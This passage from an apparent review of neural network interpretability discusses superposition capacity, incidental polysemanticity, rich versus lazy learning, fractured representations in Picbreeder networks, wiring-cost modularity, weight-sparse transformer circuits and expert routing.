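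The k² scaling comes from the overlap between random directions. Two random directions in a layer of n neurons typically overlap by about 1/√n. A readout for one feature picks up interference from up to k others, and in the worst case these contributions all have the same sign. To keep the total small, each overlap must be well below 1/k, so n has to grow as k².

The total number of features has little effect on how many neurons a layer needs, because the required number of neurons grows only with the logarithm of that total. If the number of active features stays fixed, the layer's storage capacity grows exponentially with its width, so doubling the number of neurons roughly squares the number of features it can store.

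More elaborate decoders need only about k log(M/k) neurons. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) explain in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* that sparse dictionary methods rely on the same mathematics. Guo and colleagues' critical width also has the form k log(M/k), even though their network has a simple readout. This is probably because they measured average error, whereas Garg and colleagues required accuracy on every possible combination. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved results of both kinds for on-off features in the toy model. With suitable directions, the network can identify the active features in nearly all random inputs if the number of active features is at most of order n/log M. To guarantee this for every input, that number has to be at most of order √n.

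Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, measured the benefit of overlap as the reduction in reconstruction error. They replaced the ReLU with a power function to make the proofs tractable. The reduction grows in proportion to n without overlap, but as n³ with overlap if the power function is cubic and the features are extremely sparse.

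### Computing takes more neurons than storing

A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. In the XOR example, the neuron ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) detected dots that were both on the right and bright, an AND of two features. A layer might need to compute thousands of such ANDs. Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how many neurons that takes in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*.

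They considered every task that asks for a list of M′ ANDs in a particular order. A single architecture has to be able to perform all these tasks, with only its weights changing from one to the next. There are at least M′! different tasks, since the same ANDs can appear in any order, so the weights must contain about M′ log M′ bits of information to specify one. A network with a few layers of n × n weights, and a fixed number of bits per weight, holds about n² bits. It therefore needs at least of order

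√(M′ log M′)

neurons. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most of order n²/log n new features. The bound survives if the network may make some errors.

This number is far below the exponential number of features that the same neurons could store. Superposition still helps a lot, because a layer of n neurons with a separate neuron for each AND would compute only n ANDs. Doubling the number of neurons can nearly quadruple the number of computed features. The number of weights limits how many features a layer can compute, since each new feature needs its own share of the weights. Compressing a model too far must therefore remove some of the functions it could otherwise compute.

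Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit. In its simplest part, each AND uses a random set of neurons, and the sets overlap. Each neuron in a set receives both inputs of the AND and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless both inputs are on. Averaging over the set reduces the activity from overlaps with other sets, and a threshold removes the rest.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) interprets the gap between storing and computing as evidence that models face strong pressure to compress computation into as few neurons as possible. This claim goes further than the bound, which only limits how much a model can gain by compressing. The bound also applies to whole families of tasks, and Shi and colleagues note that a network built for one fixed task can do better. They describe a design that computes every pairwise AND of its inputs with fewer neurons than the bound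 would suggest. Adler and Shavit's own construction covers only on-off features, and the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the number of features active at once.

Evidence from training is mixed. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature, which normally takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were sparse, the network shared neurons among them and used other neurons to cancel some of the resulting interference.

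Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which networks with 50 hidden neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The first network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. This looked like computation in superposition, but a later study found that the network's fixed input and output connections had added a linear mixture of the features to the task. When the researchers removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. A third study used the unmixed task and found that, under squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When the researchers penalised large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors over all 100 features, using five to seven neurons for each feature and 10 to 12 features for each neuron.

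The toy model stores features in superposition under ordinary squared error, so a shortage of neurons affects computing and storing differently. Whether a network shares neurons when it computes may depend more on how the loss weights rare, large errors.

### Limited energy and limited neurons

The effect of a limited resource depends on which resource is limited. Pressure to save energy gave each variable its own neurons in the earlier results, but here a shortage of neurons causes features to overlap. We can compare the two cases using the cat and the bicycle, this time with hidden neurons whose activity can't be negative.

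With two neurons, the network can give each object its own. Each neuron has an activity of 1 when its object is present and is otherwise silent, so the average energy is 2p. With one neuron, storing the objects with opposite signs requires a bias of 1 to keep the activity from going below zero:

h = 1 + f₁ − f₂

The neuron is now active even when the picture contains neither object. Its average energy is 1 + 2p − 2p². At p = 0.1, that is 1.18, compared with 0.2 for two separate neurons with readout weights of the same size. Sharing saves a neuron but uses about six times as much energy and introduces errors. Superposition is therefore better when there is only one neuron and activity isn't penalized, while separate neurons are better when neurons are plentiful and activity is heavily penalized.

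A network can also be limited in both neurons and energy. Suppose it has one neuron, and each unit of energy adds λ to the loss. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.09 + 0.1λ if the neuron represents only the cat, and 0.02 + 1.18λ if the cat and the bicycle share it. Sharing is better only if λ is below about 0.065. Above that, the network does better to drop the bicycle, so an energy penalty can prevent superposition even when neurons are scarce.

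The toy model has no energy penalty, and its hidden units can be negative. Ordinary training has no energy penalty either, so if language models have more useful features than neurons, we should expect those features to overlap. But Barez and colleagues still regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

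## How initialisation and the course of training leave their mark

The causes described so far mostly determine which code is best for a network. But training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss, without comparing all possible codes. When several codes are equally good, the one the network learns can therefore depend on the starting weights.

### Two features with the same favourite neuron

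A neuron can become polysemantic by accident, even in a layer with neurons to spare. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and demonstrate it in a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. Their version has n features and m hidden neurons, with m at least as large as n. (Here n counts features, not neurons.) Each input contains exactly one feature. The list W_i holds the weights that connect feature i to the m neurons, and training minimises the sum over all features of

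(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_j ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ Σ_k |W_ik|

The first term is zero when the network reproduces feature i at full strength. The second penalises any output that feature i causes for another feature j. The third is a sparsity penalty on the sum of absolute weights.

Leaving aside interference and constant factors, the size of each weight changes at the rate

(1 − |W_i|²) |W_ik| − λ

Each weight's growth is proportional to its size, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights above λ/(1 − |W_i|²) therefore grow, and those below it shrink. With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when |W_i|² is 0.9, and 0.2 when it is 0.95. As the feature approaches full strength, the threshold rises, and larger and larger weights shrink to zero until only one is left. The remaining weight usually belongs to the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight.

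Because the starting weights are random, two given features have the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of pairs with a shared favourite is

n(n − 1)/(2m) ≈ n²/(2m)

If 100 features each land on a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will share a neuron on average, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. Two people in a small group often share a birthday for the same reason.

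Only some of these pairs end up sharing a neuron. If both features have weights of the same sign, each causes a false output for the other, and this interference shrinks the smaller weight until another neuron takes over that feature. If the signs differ, the output ReLU removes the false output, as it did for the cat and the bicycle that shared a neuron. The signs differ half the time, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up with two features, or two to three in the example.

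Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons closely followed the formula, including its factor of 1/4. The formula gives 64 such neurons for the narrowest network and four for the widest.

Adding neurons therefore helps, but slowly. With 100 features, it takes more than 2,500 neurons to bring the expected number of accidents below one. Further training doesn't help in this model, because a shared neuron and two separate neurons have exactly the same loss. The sparsity penalty also keeps training from separating the features, since moving part of a feature to an unused neuron temporarily raises the sum of absolute weights. Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because every rotation of the code is then equally good and every neuron has some weight for every feature. Shi and colleagues note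 that noise can preserve these accidents in the same way as a sparsity penalty.

One simplification behind the result is that the features never occur together. If they did, their opposite signs would cancel and the network would miss both, so separating them would have some benefit. Lecomte and colleagues think rare co-occurrence is realistic for unrelated features, but this experiment didn't vary it. A rough calculation suggests that co-occurrence would have to act early. Once two features share a neuron, moving one of them by a small amount φ reduces the error in proportion to φ² but raises the penalty in proportion to φ. For small enough φ, the penalty rises by more than the error falls, so the features stay where they are.

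Second, the hidden neurons can have negative activity. A ReLU on the hidden layer would silence the neuron for the feature with the negative weight, so this way of sharing would not work. Shi and colleagues report that researchers have also observed the mechanism in trained models.

Superposition could produce similar neurons. To test whether it did, Shi and colleagues would check whether a specified decoder can recover more features than the layer has neurons.

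### Small and large starting weights

The size of the starting weights also affects how mixed the trained code is. Suppose training adds 0.5 to a hidden unit's weight for position and nothing to its weight for brightness. If both weights started at 0.01, the unit ends with 0.51 and 0.01, and is almost a pure position neuron. If they started at 3 and −2, it ends with 3.5 and −2, which is nearly the same random mixture as before.

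In simplified terms, a network that starts with small weights learns in the rich regime, where its hidden units acquire the structure of the task. A network that starts with large weights learns in the lazy regime, where its hidden layer stays close to a random projection of the input. That projection already contains enough nonlinear mixtures for the readout to solve the task, so most of the useful learning happens in the readout.

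The relative sizes of the layers' initial weights matter too. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) solved the learning process exactly for deep linear networks and found that they become lazy when either layer's weights start much larger than the other's. A network can then have a task-agnostic representation in one layer and a structured one in the other.

*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) compares the two regimes on a context-dependent task. The network received an image of a blurry blob and a cue to judge either the blob's horizontal position (task A) or its vertical position (task B). It had one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the researchers varied only the scale of the starting weights.

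| | Rich (scale 0.01) | Lazy (scale 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions containing 95% of the hidden layer's variance | 6 | 9 |
| Dimensions needed for full accuracy | 3 | 8 |
| Learning speed | Slower | Up to ten times faster |
| Accuracy with noisy input | Higher | Lower |

The lazy networks kept both positions in both tasks. The rich networks compressed the irrelevant position and placed the two relevant ones along perpendicular directions. Changing the learning rate didn't remove this difference.

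Flesch and colleagues traced the rich solution to the weights from the task cues. If a hidden unit has a positive weight from cue A and a negative weight from cue B, the negative input keeps it below zero in task B, so its ReLU outputs zero. The unit can then encode horizontal position for task A without interfering with task B, while a unit with the opposite cue weights encodes vertical position for task B. Up to about 60% of the units in rich networks were active in only one task, and these units are mixed but orderly, like the neurons for ripe snacks.

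Chance also affected which units became specialised. Units that started with strong positive weights from both cues stayed active in both tasks and learned a compromise between the two rules. Removing them had no effect on accuracy, whereas removing the specialised units reduced it to about 70%. In lazy networks, removing either group had similar effects.

The random start determined each unit's role, but the same kinds of unit appeared in every rich network. When Flesch and colleagues added weight decay to a network with large starting weights, it developed the rich solution, so initialisation doesn't decide the outcome alone, and ordinary training may erase some of its effect.

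Besides making networks resistant to noise, rich learning can help them generalise to new inputs. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trained networks to decide whether two symbols were the same. Rich networks learned a rule that worked for new symbols. Lazy ones relied on statistical differences between "same" and "different" examples, so they needed far more training data, and their performance depended strongly on the number of input dimensions.

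### Rich codes in human and monkey brains

Flesch and colleagues also taught 32 people a version of the task with pictures of trees. In one context, the density of the branches determined whether to plant the tree, and in the other the density of the leaves did. The participants had to learn this from rewards and penalties. Their accuracy rose from 64% before training to 88% afterwards, when they did the task in a brain scanner.

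Activity in early visual cortex mainly followed branch density in both contexts. In parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, the patterns resembled those of rich networks, with the irrelevant density in each context compressed and the relevant densities at right angles. People whose patterns better matched this arrangement also followed the two rules more closely in their choices, with moderate correlations of 0.27 to 0.38 depending on the region.

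Capturing 95% of the variance took 15 to 19 dimensions in the prefrontal and parietal regions, compared with nine in visual cortex, which fits less well with the theory that rich learning produces a low-dimensional code. Flesch and colleagues found that two dimensions were enough to detect the right-angle arrangement, so the other dimensions may reflect noise or processes unrelated to the task. Brain scans also can't show whether single neurons specialise, because they measure blood flow, which reflects the combined activity of many neurons.

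The researchers reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. In monkey A, the recordings matched the rich solution, and about 65% of the responsive neurons were selective for colour in the colour task or for motion in the motion task. In monkey F, a code for colour alone fitted best, so the single-neuron evidence for the rich solution comes only from monkey A. Even in monkey A, the code represented both colour and motion early in the trial and became task-specific later.

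These results don't show that brains start with small synaptic weights. Flesch and colleagues describe the starting scale as a way to generate different codes in a model, and suggest that the amount of training or the need to generalise could determine which code a brain develops. That could reconcile their results with the high-dimensional prefrontal codes that Rigotti and colleagues found in monkeys, since the monkeys had to remember a small set of unrelated images.

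### Two networks that draw the same skull

The order in which a network learns things may matter as much as its starting weights. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of networks that came to produce the same picture in different ways.

One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and selected the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that drew them to make the next generation. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws the whole picture. Any hidden unit's activity across all pixels can be drawn the same way, so a researcher can see everything the unit does.

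Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that produces a picture of a skull and rewrote it as an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two outputs looked identical, but the hidden units differed. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the units showed irregular patches, and the left and right halves matched only at the output.

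Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changing any single weight distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's code a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several separate mechanisms, and entangled because changing one aspect of the picture also changes others. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent aspects separate. These terms describe the whole computation, so they don't correspond exactly to mixed and modular codes; for example, a network could have one readable neuron per feature and still compute the same thing twice.

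Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network has an orderly code that is merely rotated away from its neurons. They looked for better axes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and still found disorder. They also changed the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The Picbreeder network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained network's skull didn't. This makes a simple rotation unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a more complicated transformation.

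Their explanation is that Picbreeder's users found symmetry first, then something like a face, and only later a skull. Each step built on the structure already there. Gradient descent went directly towards the skull and learned the two halves separately. The difference may be due more to the fixed target than to gradient descent, since in an earlier experiment the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced much larger networks when it had to match a Picbreeder image than when users discovered the image freely.

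### What the skull says about large models

The comparison shows that two networks with the same output can differ greatly inside, so low loss doesn't guarantee an orderly code. It doesn't show that large language models are disordered. The skull network learned a single image, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might force a network to represent symmetry once, though they had not tried this. People also selected the Picbreeder networks for pictures that vary in appealing ways, which probably favoured meaningful weights.

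For large models, Kumar and colleagues' evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for counting objects and animals. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They reply that better coverage of the data could hide a fractured code without repairing it. That is possible, but then neither the failure nor its disappearance can show whether the model uses one counting mechanism or several. Someone would have to look inside the model to find out.

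Later work has challenged the idea that gradient descent needs an open-ended search to find orderly codes. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the special wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its other weights and trained it with gradient descent. Partly symmetric hidden units emerged, though the result was fragile and less orderly than the original. The outcome also depended on depth, and the best depth differed for each picture. Their measure is the share of weights that can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the object. The test is generous because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes.

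Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept the architecture and changed the loss. They trained a second network to compress the activity of the first network's hidden units, and penalised the first network when this compression failed. On a Picbreeder butterfly, the hidden units became much more regular, with nearly identical output. This regularity is partly what the penalty trains for, so a second experiment, on arithmetic, is more informative.

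In that experiment, a transformer was trained on division modulo 97. Networks often memorise the training examples of such tasks long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay alone, one transformer fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to generalise. Regular patterns formed gradually in its units during that time, so a network's code can keep changing long after its training accuracy has levelled off. The compression penalty reduced the number of steps to generalisation about twelvefold, counting only the transformer's steps and not the computation used to train the second network.

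Orderly codes may also be easier to update. Lehman and Stanley (2026) illustrate this with the function y = |x| in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. A network built by hand can control the slope on both sides of zero with one weight. If further training on positive x changes that weight, the negative side changes to match, and training back to the original slope restores both. A network trained from scratch tends to handle the two sides with unrelated weights, so repeated training on one side gradually corrupts the other.

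In both this task and one with Picbreeder images, the unified networks forgot substantially less. They lost the advantage when the new pattern conflicted with their structure or when the slope changed too much. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the skull study, and the networks are again very small. Still, the experiments give a measurable reason to care how a network represents a function it already computes correctly.

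### Do separate models have the same accidents?

If chance decides which features share a neuron, different features should share neurons in independently trained networks. Two features that share a neuron in one network have only a 1/m chance of sharing one in another, where m is the number of neurons in each network. In the example with 100 features and 1,000 neurons, five pairs of features share a neuron, and we would have to compare about 200 pairs of networks to find one of those feature pairs sharing a neuron in both.

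Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, found much more agreement between two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. They took features from sparse autoencoders and measured interference as the cosine of the angle between two features' directions. They found 459,229 pairs of features that had a cosine above 0.4 in both models even though their descriptions seemed unrelated. Two language models checked each pair for a less obvious connection, such as a cause and its effect, and at least one of them found a plausible one in only 27.7% of the pairs.

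Some of the patterns also carried over to larger models. Gong and colleagues added text associated with an interfering feature to the start of a prompt and checked whether words for the target feature entered the model's 30 most likely next words. For science words in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this happened 48% of the time, compared with 42% when the added text was random. The effect was similarly small for some other types of feature and not noticeable for several more. Gong and colleagues conclude that their findings directly challenge the view that polysemanticity is an accident of training.

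The findings count against the idea that interference is purely random, but they hardly test Lecomte and colleagues' mechanism. Gong and colleagues compared feature directions across whole layers and did not examine which features share a neuron. They also selected pairs with positive cosines, whereas two features that end up sharing a neuron in the toy model point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

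The same pairs could also recur for more ordinary reasons. Each autoencoder's 32,768 features form more than 500 million pairs, so even a large number of matches is hard to interpret without knowing how many would arise by chance. The autoencoders may also create some of the patterns themselves. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows that they can merge features that often occur together, and similar training texts would contain many of the same combinations.

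Two features with unrelated descriptions could also interfere because they respond to the same spelling, as with "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found effects of shared word forms in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2's autoencoders, 18% to 32% of the active features in each layer failed to distinguish different senses of a word. Gong and colleagues' follow-up test also suggests hidden connections in the data. When GPT-5-mini had to choose which of two pairs was more closely related, it picked the pair with high interference 64.3% of the time, although both pairs had equally dissimilar descriptions.

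Regularities in the text may determine which features have similar directions, while the random starting weights determine which neurons carry those features. Training the same model on the same text from several random starts would test this more directly. If the same two features shared a neuron in much more than 1/m of the runs, chance alone could not explain it.

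## How sparse connections and routing change the code

Connections use resources beyond the energy that activity uses. In a brain, a nerve fibre takes up space and material, and signals need time and energy to travel along it. The penalty on squared weights doesn't account for this, because it is the same for every rotation of a code, while the number of connections depends on the rotation. Suppose a dot's position and brightness reach a layer on two separate inputs and leave it on two separate outputs. Two modular neurons need four connections, one in and one out for each variable. Two rotated neurons need eight, because each receives and sends both variables.

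The range of the data doesn't affect how many connections each code needs. For the dots that never reached the corners, the rotated code used less energy, but it still needs twice as many connections. The number changes with the task, however, and both codes need six connections if the network has to output the sum and the difference of the two variables.

### Wiring cost in brains and evolved networks

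Neuroscientists have long suggested that pressure to save wiring might produce modules as a side effect. Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested this in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013) by evolving small simulated networks. They define a module as a cluster of neurons with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. This definition describes structural modularity, which is about how the network is wired, rather than functional modularity, which is about what its parts do.

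Each network received eight pixels as input and had to indicate whether the left four and the right four both contained one of a set of target patterns. Separate parts of the network could process each side before a last step combined the answers. The researchers ran 50 trials that selected for accuracy alone, and 50 that also selected, more weakly, for a low summed squared length of all connections. After 25,000 generations, they divided each network into the clearest clusters they could find and calculated Q, the share of connections that fall within clusters minus the share expected if the connections were random.

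The modularity score Q was 0.42 with the wiring cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right pixels fell into different clusters in 56% of the trials with the cost and in none of the others. Selecting for accuracy alone didn't produce modules because many non-modular networks also solve the task perfectly. The wiring cost steered evolution away from those networks. It also raised the typical network's accuracy from 98% to 100%, perhaps because there were fewer connections to tune. When the task changed to detecting an object on either side, networks that had evolved with the wiring cost typically adapted in 3 generations, while the others took 65.

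Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of their length, gave similar results, which matters for artificial networks because their neurons have no location. The wiring penalty also raised Q, but by a smaller amount, when the task was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which doesn't divide into parts. Clusters in the wiring are therefore weak evidence that a network has divided up its task.

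Wiring cost seems to explain much of how real nervous systems are organized, but not all of it. *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* reconstructs two nervous systems from a few constraints. Low wiring cost largely accounted for the modules in the macaque cortex, which overlap with groups of neighbouring areas. For the worm *C. elegans*, which has many of its neurons crowded into its head, the reconstruction also needed a constraint that favours short paths between neurons.

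### Separate wiring without separate functions

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether building structural modules into a network from the start leads to separate functions. They trained recurrent networks made of two groups of 25 neurons, and each group received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if one was odd and the other even. Each group could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other group a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

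Neurons were fully connected within their group, and the researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups. For this layout,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when the groups are cut off. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways: by decoding the digits from each group, by removing a group, and by checking how a group's activity changed with each digit. Even with Q above 0.4, which they consider very modular, the groups were only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum.

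This is probably because a Q of 0.4 still leaves far more connections between the groups than they need to send one bit. In the formula, this Q corresponds to p = 1/9, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Nothing in the task stops a group from passing on all its information about its digit.

The groups specialised more when resources were scarcer. When each group received only its own digit, the number of connections between the groups affected specialisation most. When both groups received both digits, group size mattered most, and the groups specialised once neither was large enough to recognise both digits alone. A narrow bottleneck before the output and a shared readout also encouraged specialisation. With separate readouts, one group often determined every output, so it needed information about both digits.

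The finding about group size is compatible with the toy models, in which a shortage of neurons makes features share them. Béna and Goodman measured whole groups, and a group that recognises only one digit can still consist of mixed neurons. A small group can also recognise one digit while the neighbouring group recognises the other, which isn't possible in a single crowded layer.

Specialisation also disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because information about one was then also information about the other. Unlike Dorrell and colleagues' measure of modularity, decoding a digit from a group doesn't by itself correct for this overlap.

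Dividing a task into independent parts isn't enough to produce a modular code. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks that had to hold two independent items in memory developed mixed selectivity unless training penalised information shared between two groups of neurons. With the penalty, the groups' functions separated before their connections did.

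### Transformers with most weights at zero

Language models are normally trained without a penalty on the number of connections, and almost all of their weights are nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers with a limit on that number. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights in use and gradually tightened the limit, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again because the optimiser still computes updates for it.

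When weights are sparse, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up scarce connections. Sparse weights also give the stream a privileged basis, because rotating it would make the sparse matrices around it dense. Ordinary transformers lack such a basis in principle. Gao and colleagues also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero, so sparse weights may not fully explain their results.

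The models learned to predict Python code. To find out how a model did a task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An algorithm then learned which nodes to remove, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to one coordinate of the stream. Removing a node meant freezing its activation at its average over the training text. The remaining nodes formed the circuit for the task, and the circuit's size was the number of nonzero weights, or edges, between them.

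At any given level of task performance, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task, which shows that the circuit was necessary.

### A circuit that closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to an opening double quote and another to an opening single quote. Both add a positive number to one coordinate of the residual stream, which therefore records that a string has opened. They also add to a second coordinate, a positive number for a double quote and a negative number for a single quote.

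The second step uses an attention head, which compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and copies a value from wherever the two match. In this head, the first coordinate supplies the key and the second the value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote, copies its type and raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

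The second coordinate stores its two quote types with opposite signs, as the shared unit did for the cat and the bicycle. Here this is easy to read because the two types are mutually exclusive, so they amount to one variable. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in all, most of which do something else. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text.

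A second circuit tracks whether a list is nested inside another. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model miss a bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this on the unpruned model, and it failed as predicted. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors. These results are more convincing evidence for the explanation than the circuit's own accuracy, because the explanation predicted new mistakes in the unpruned model.

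### What the sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Some of this may be avoidable, since many neurons stop responding during training, but Gao and colleagues don't expect models with scattered zero weights ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. Making a model sparser without changing its size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, though the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

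Leo Gao explains why he accepts that drawback in an online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. When features overlap in a dense model, the weights can appear to connect unrelated features. A weight-sparse model doesn't have these accidental connections, provided that single neurons and coordinates are the right units to call features.

To study an existing dense model, the team trained a sparse model beside it, along with small networks that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and converted that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

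### Can pruning invent a circuit?

A small circuit that solves a task isn't necessarily how the full model solves it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and also found smaller circuits in the sparse ones, clearly on two tasks and less so on a third. He then ran the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task. Each prompt described what a named person did and stopped where "he" or "she" would normally follow, but the correct next word was "is" for a man and "when" for a woman. With about 30 nodes, the pruned model was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary task, with "he" and "she", took about 10. Nothing in training would have taught the model the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have created the behaviour through the selection of what to remove.

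In another test, the model read about two people and had to choose "him" or "her" for the first one. Drori pruned it using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. When the genders matched, the full model still got 81% correct, but many of the pruned circuits almost always failed. These circuits apparently used the opposite of the second person's gender, a shortcut the full model can't have been relying on.

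Drori set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average because this gave smaller circuits, but in hindsight he suspects that averages would have been more faithful. His results are therefore stronger evidence against judging circuits by size and accuracy than against Gao and colleagues' circuits. He criticizes the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training is promising.

### Describing one weight at a time

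Researchers can test individual weights without first choosing a task and pruning a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for where the weight matters, each as a short Python function. One rule checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

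To pass, a rule had to apply to at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The researchers chose the best rule on one sample of text and tested it on others. In the stricter test, the rule's average score over ten new samples had to be reliably high.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one new sample | Nonzero weights that pass the stricter test |
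|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model (sparse) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model (sparse) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model (dense) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, the share for sparse models is 12 to 31%. The figure depends heavily on the test. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted it by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Pythia's training text was much more varied, which could make its weights harder to describe for reasons unrelated to sparsity.

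Part of the gap may arise because individual weights have smaller effects in dense models. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, and few of the sampled weights had a large effect when removed. Weights with tiny effects are hard to describe reliably, whatever they do. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the high-impact weights passed the stricter test.

Examining single weights can also reveal distinctions that don't show in a neuron's activity. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and different weights among its nine inputs matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But a rule describes only where a weight matters, not what it computes there. The rules are also simple, mostly checks on one or two neighbouring words, so a weight that tracks meaning over a whole sentence would not match a rule even if it had one clear role.

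### Routing as a cheaper kind of sparsity

Many large models already use another kind of sparsity, called mixture of experts. The weights inside each expert are dense, but the router leaves most experts idle for each token. This saves computation, whereas scattered zero weights waste it. It might also reduce superposition, since an expert that handles only some of the text has fewer features to fit into its neurons.

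Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared experts with ordinary feed-forward blocks in 12 language models. They used 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code and the typesetting language LaTeX, and collected 5,000 tokens for each concept, half of them examples of it. They then used k-sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier on only the k neurons whose average activity differs most between examples and non-examples. A single neuron carries the concept if k = 1 works as well as k = 64, while the concept is spread over many neurons if accuracy keeps rising with k.

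They repeated this for every layer and every expert, with k from 1 to 64, and reported the best result for each concept. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when the classifier finds every example with no false positives. With one neuron, the experts often scored close to 1, while dense models with the same number of active weights often scored poorly. The gap was widest at k = 1 and appeared for nearly every concept.

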